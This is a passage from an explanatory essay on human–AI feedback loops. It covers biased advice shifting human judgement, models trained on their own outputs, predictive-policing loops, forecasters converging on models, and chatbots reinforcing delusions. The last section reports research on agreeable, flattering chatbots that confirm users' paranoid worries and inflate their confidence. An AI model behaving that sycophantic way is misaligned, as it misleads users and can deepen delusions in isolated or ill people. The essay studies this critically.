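An accurate machine has a γ of 0, so a loop that includes one should gradually reduce a bias. Von Felten mentions forthcoming work consistent with this, in which unbiased advice helped users of a disease-screening tool judge how common different diseases were. However, people may not notice whether their machine is accurate or biased. In the dot experiment, participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

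Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they requested photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44% of these jobs. Participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, viewed the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then picked again. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

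### How far to trust these results

Even the face experiment completed the loop only once. Nobody retrained the network on the last group's answers, so it is unknown whether the next version would have been more biased. γ couldn't stay at 5 in any case, because another fivefold increase would take the last group's 11-point bias past 50 points, the maximum possible when half the sets are happy. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

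They repeated several of the results with new participants, but no independent group seems to have replicated the whole sequence. Vicente and Matute found that people keep making the errors of an adviser that doesn't change, which supports the human part of that sequence.

Having read hundreds of papers in the field, Collins (2025) complains in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that researchers rarely preregister their plans and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. He doesn't discuss Glickman and Sharot's work, but his rule of changing one's mind only slightly until independent preregistered replications agree seems right for the size of their effects. The direction of those effects is easier to believe because many other experiments show people following biased advice.

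### When a model trains on its own answers

A feedback loop can form even if the model doesn't change anyone's mind. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) consider a program that labels photographs. Some people label their own pictures online, while others let the program do it. When developers collect these pictures to train the next version, they gather both kinds of label, and the program's mistakes look like human descriptions.

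Suppose a collection of pictures shows women who work in hospitals. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the pictures don't show which are which. A program that always gives the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If adding these pictures doubles the size of the collection, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, and the next version is trained on even more skewed data.

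A program could instead pick labels at random in the proportions it has learned. It would call two-thirds of the new women nurses, and the share would stay at 67%. Models whose outputs resemble samples from their training data are more stable because they roughly preserve the proportions in that data. Random picking is less accurate here, though, getting 56% of the labels right compared with 67% for always saying "nurse".

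Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the resulting model's bias stays within a small amount, δ (delta), of the bias in its training data. Each round adds m new labels from people and k from the latest model. They prove that the model's bias can then never exceed the original human level by more than:

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

For example, suppose the model supplies 80% of the new labels and always leans 2 points further than its training data. The formula gives a limit of 2 × 5 = 10 points. The lean stops growing there because a mixture of 80% model labels and 20% unbiased human labels leans by 8 points, and a model trained on that mixture leans by 10 again. If people supplied half of the labels, the limit would be 4 points, and if they supplied none, the lean would grow without limit.

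The proof assumes that people's own labels never change and that δ doesn't rise as the data grow. The officer's case differs because her own labels were changing, so the bias kept growing.

### What happened over many rounds

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory by repeatedly retraining models, with the model supplying either 50% or 80% of the new labels. The results depended heavily on the task. In a collection of small pictures, half of them dogs, the share that the model labeled as dogs rose over about 90 rounds by only 0.3 percentage points when it supplied half the new labels and 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. The model's accuracy improved over the same period because the collection had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

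A model that described people's activities in photographs was far less stable. For activities that the data associated more with women, 70% of the people were female, but the first model labelled 90% of them as female. After 16 rounds it labelled 95% or 97% as female, depending on the share of machine labels. For activities associated with men, its bias towards labelling people as male also grew. The theorem gives no useful limit here, because a δ of 20 points puts the limit above 100%.

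With text, the method of choosing words made a large difference. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences. One version searched for the most probable continuation, and another picked at random among the likely next words. Over the rounds, the searching version became repetitive, with quotation marks rising from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion, while the sampling version went from 0.4 to 0.6. The searching version's toxicity also fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the human text. So a loop can move a model further from its human source in a direction that people would welcome.

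Training the searching version five times as long, until it nearly memorised its data, reduced the final number of quotation marks to 0.8. It also made the completions less coherent and more likely to repeat training text word for word.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues claim that biases compound in this way, making each new model more distorted than the last. The retraining experiments show that this can happen, but not that it always does. A model drifts very little if it stays close to its data and enough of the human labels are unaffected.

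### Human data that are partly the machine's

The limit holds only if people actually made the decisions labeled as human. Taori and Hashimoto note that researchers in machine translation and speech recognition have already had to deal with model output in their training data. Something similar could easily happen at the bank. Suppose its records show 100 new decisions, 50 by the software and 50 by the officer. If she copied the software's score in 30 of hers, the true human share is 20%, and the limit on the model's bias is 5δ, although the bank thinks it is 2δ.

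Taori and Hashimoto suggest putting hidden marks in model output and improving the programs that detect it. Neither would reveal the model's influence on a judgement the officer formed alone after years of looking at scores. The bank would do better to have some decisions made by staff who have never seen the scores, and to check both groups' decisions against repayments.

A developer may also accidentally increase the share of machine-written text in the training data. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. If so, a developer who uses a model to pick the best training documents will tend to pick machine-written ones.

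Random sampling doesn't change the mixture on average, but rare things can still disappear. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and each model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the one before. The phrase has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case no later model can learn it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports experiments in which language models were trained in successive generations. By the tenth, the models had drifted towards regular word forms, the most common word order and a smaller range of constructions, and rare constructions were especially likely to be lost.

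Chains of people may behave in much the same way. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a prediction from research on learning that, if each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expected. If every learner kept 80% of what the last one passed on and filled in the rest from expectation, 11% of the original would remain after ten learners.

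Adding new human material interrupts such a chain, but the safe proportion depends on the task. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, 50% human material was ample for the dogs but barely helped with the photographs of people.

### Loops that change what gets recorded

Some feedback loops distort the data a model receives without changing anyone's judgement. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Danielle Ensign's team in which a program sends police to the districts with the most predicted crime. Officers find crimes where they patrol, those crimes go into the data, and the program sends more officers to the same places. The simulated distribution of crime ended up nothing like the historical one.

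Two districts can have equal crime even though police happen to have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. If every patrol goes to the district with the higher count, and only patrols record crime, the gap in recorded crime widens every day, even without any prejudice. This is the selective labels problem repeated daily. Ensign's team corrected it by making the program less likely to send police back to a district as the crimes they discovered there entered the data.

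Making a program more accurate doesn't always fix a feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues also describe a theoretical study of recommendation programs, in which a program that predicted people's tastes perfectly narrowed their interests quickly. Some randomness in what they chose slowed the narrowing. The dots in Glickman and Sharot's experiment had a true direction that an accurate program could reveal, but a person's taste can change in response to the prediction.

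Outsiders know little about how these feedback loops behave on real platforms. To follow one, a researcher would need to know what the program recommended each time, how people reacted, and when the company retrained the program. Pedreschi and colleagues report that existing data usually include only what people chose.

### Looking for a shift among forecasters

If people absorb models' errors, public forecasts might have moved towards the models' forecasts since chatbots became popular. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this shift on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Spiro gave 568 yes/no questions with known answers to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

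The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster. This is sound practical advice, because averaging three forecasts with errors this similar removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with 67% for independent errors.

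The correlation is much weaker evidence that the models share a bias. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and every model faced the same outcomes. Suppose two people know nothing and independently guess probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for questions that turn out "yes" half the time. Their errors will correlate at 0.86, because both people will usually guess too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these are comparable only if the researchers measured errors the same way.

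Spiro looked for a shift in the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models', but also towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecasts. This is a rough estimate of α for the crowd, with a plausible range of −2.7% to 7.3%, so the shift could easily be chance.

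The test had a power of 23%, meaning that if the true effect were as small as the one Spiro observed, a study of this size would detect it less than one time in four. So the result can't rule out a small influence, though it counts against a large one on Metaculus. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually hard to mislead, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. The "after" forecasts date from early 2023, before any 2024 model was available, so the test only works if the ChatGPT of that time leaned the same way as the 2024 models.

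Spiro also compared human and model errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, both people and models overestimated the chance of events most on questions about technology, followed by questions about society. Their errors had a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects, and Spiro infers from this that the models inherited human biases.

The inference fits what other researchers have found about text, but this evidence for it is weak. The correlation has only five data points, one per subject (p = 0.053), and the earlier technology figure is based on 16 questions. The people and the models also answered many of the same questions. If several promising inventions failed to arrive, both groups could have overestimated technology without learning from each other. The correlation was −0.28 after ChatGPT, but that change could also be due to chance.

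### Beliefs that grow within a conversation

A feedback loop can form between a single user and a chatbot, without any retraining. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a suspicion the user voices affects the rest of the exchange. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that a person and a chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs in this way. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

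On their account, the process begins when a user voices a worry and a chatbot that training has made agreeable treats it as plausible. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, so the user takes the reply as confirmation from a well-informed outsider. The user writes the next message with more certainty, and the chatbot adapts to that too. A friend might object, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's objections can tell it to behave differently or start again.

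Dohnány and colleagues illustrated this with 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia and worried that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The chatbot played one of six characters, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in a user's message predicted higher paranoia in the chatbot's reply (coefficient 0.45), which in turn predicted higher paranoia in the user's next message (0.37).

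No person took part, so the simulation shows that a chatbot adapts to a suspicious user but not that a real user would adapt to the chatbot. The coefficients multiply to about 0.17, so a rise in the user's paranoia leads to a rise roughly a sixth as large in the user's next message. That alone doesn't imply a runaway process. For a belief to keep growing, each side would also have to retain much of what it had expressed before.

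There is some evidence from people. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a flattering model made users more confident that they were in the right and more willing to use it again. In the Oxford paper, Dohnány and colleagues report that two of them have seen similar cases in British mental health clinics, among patients with emerging psychosis or mania. These cases can't show whether the chatbot worsened the illness or the illness led to heavy chatbot use. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the process is.

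They expect the risk to be greatest for people who are isolated or who form firm beliefs on little evidence. They want clinicians to ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, and they propose a public reporting system like the one Britain uses for side effects of medicines. They also criticise safety tests that rely on short simulated conversations, since real ones can last for days. Starting a new conversation clears the earlier messages, but a chatbot with a memory of past conversations may bring the same beliefs back.
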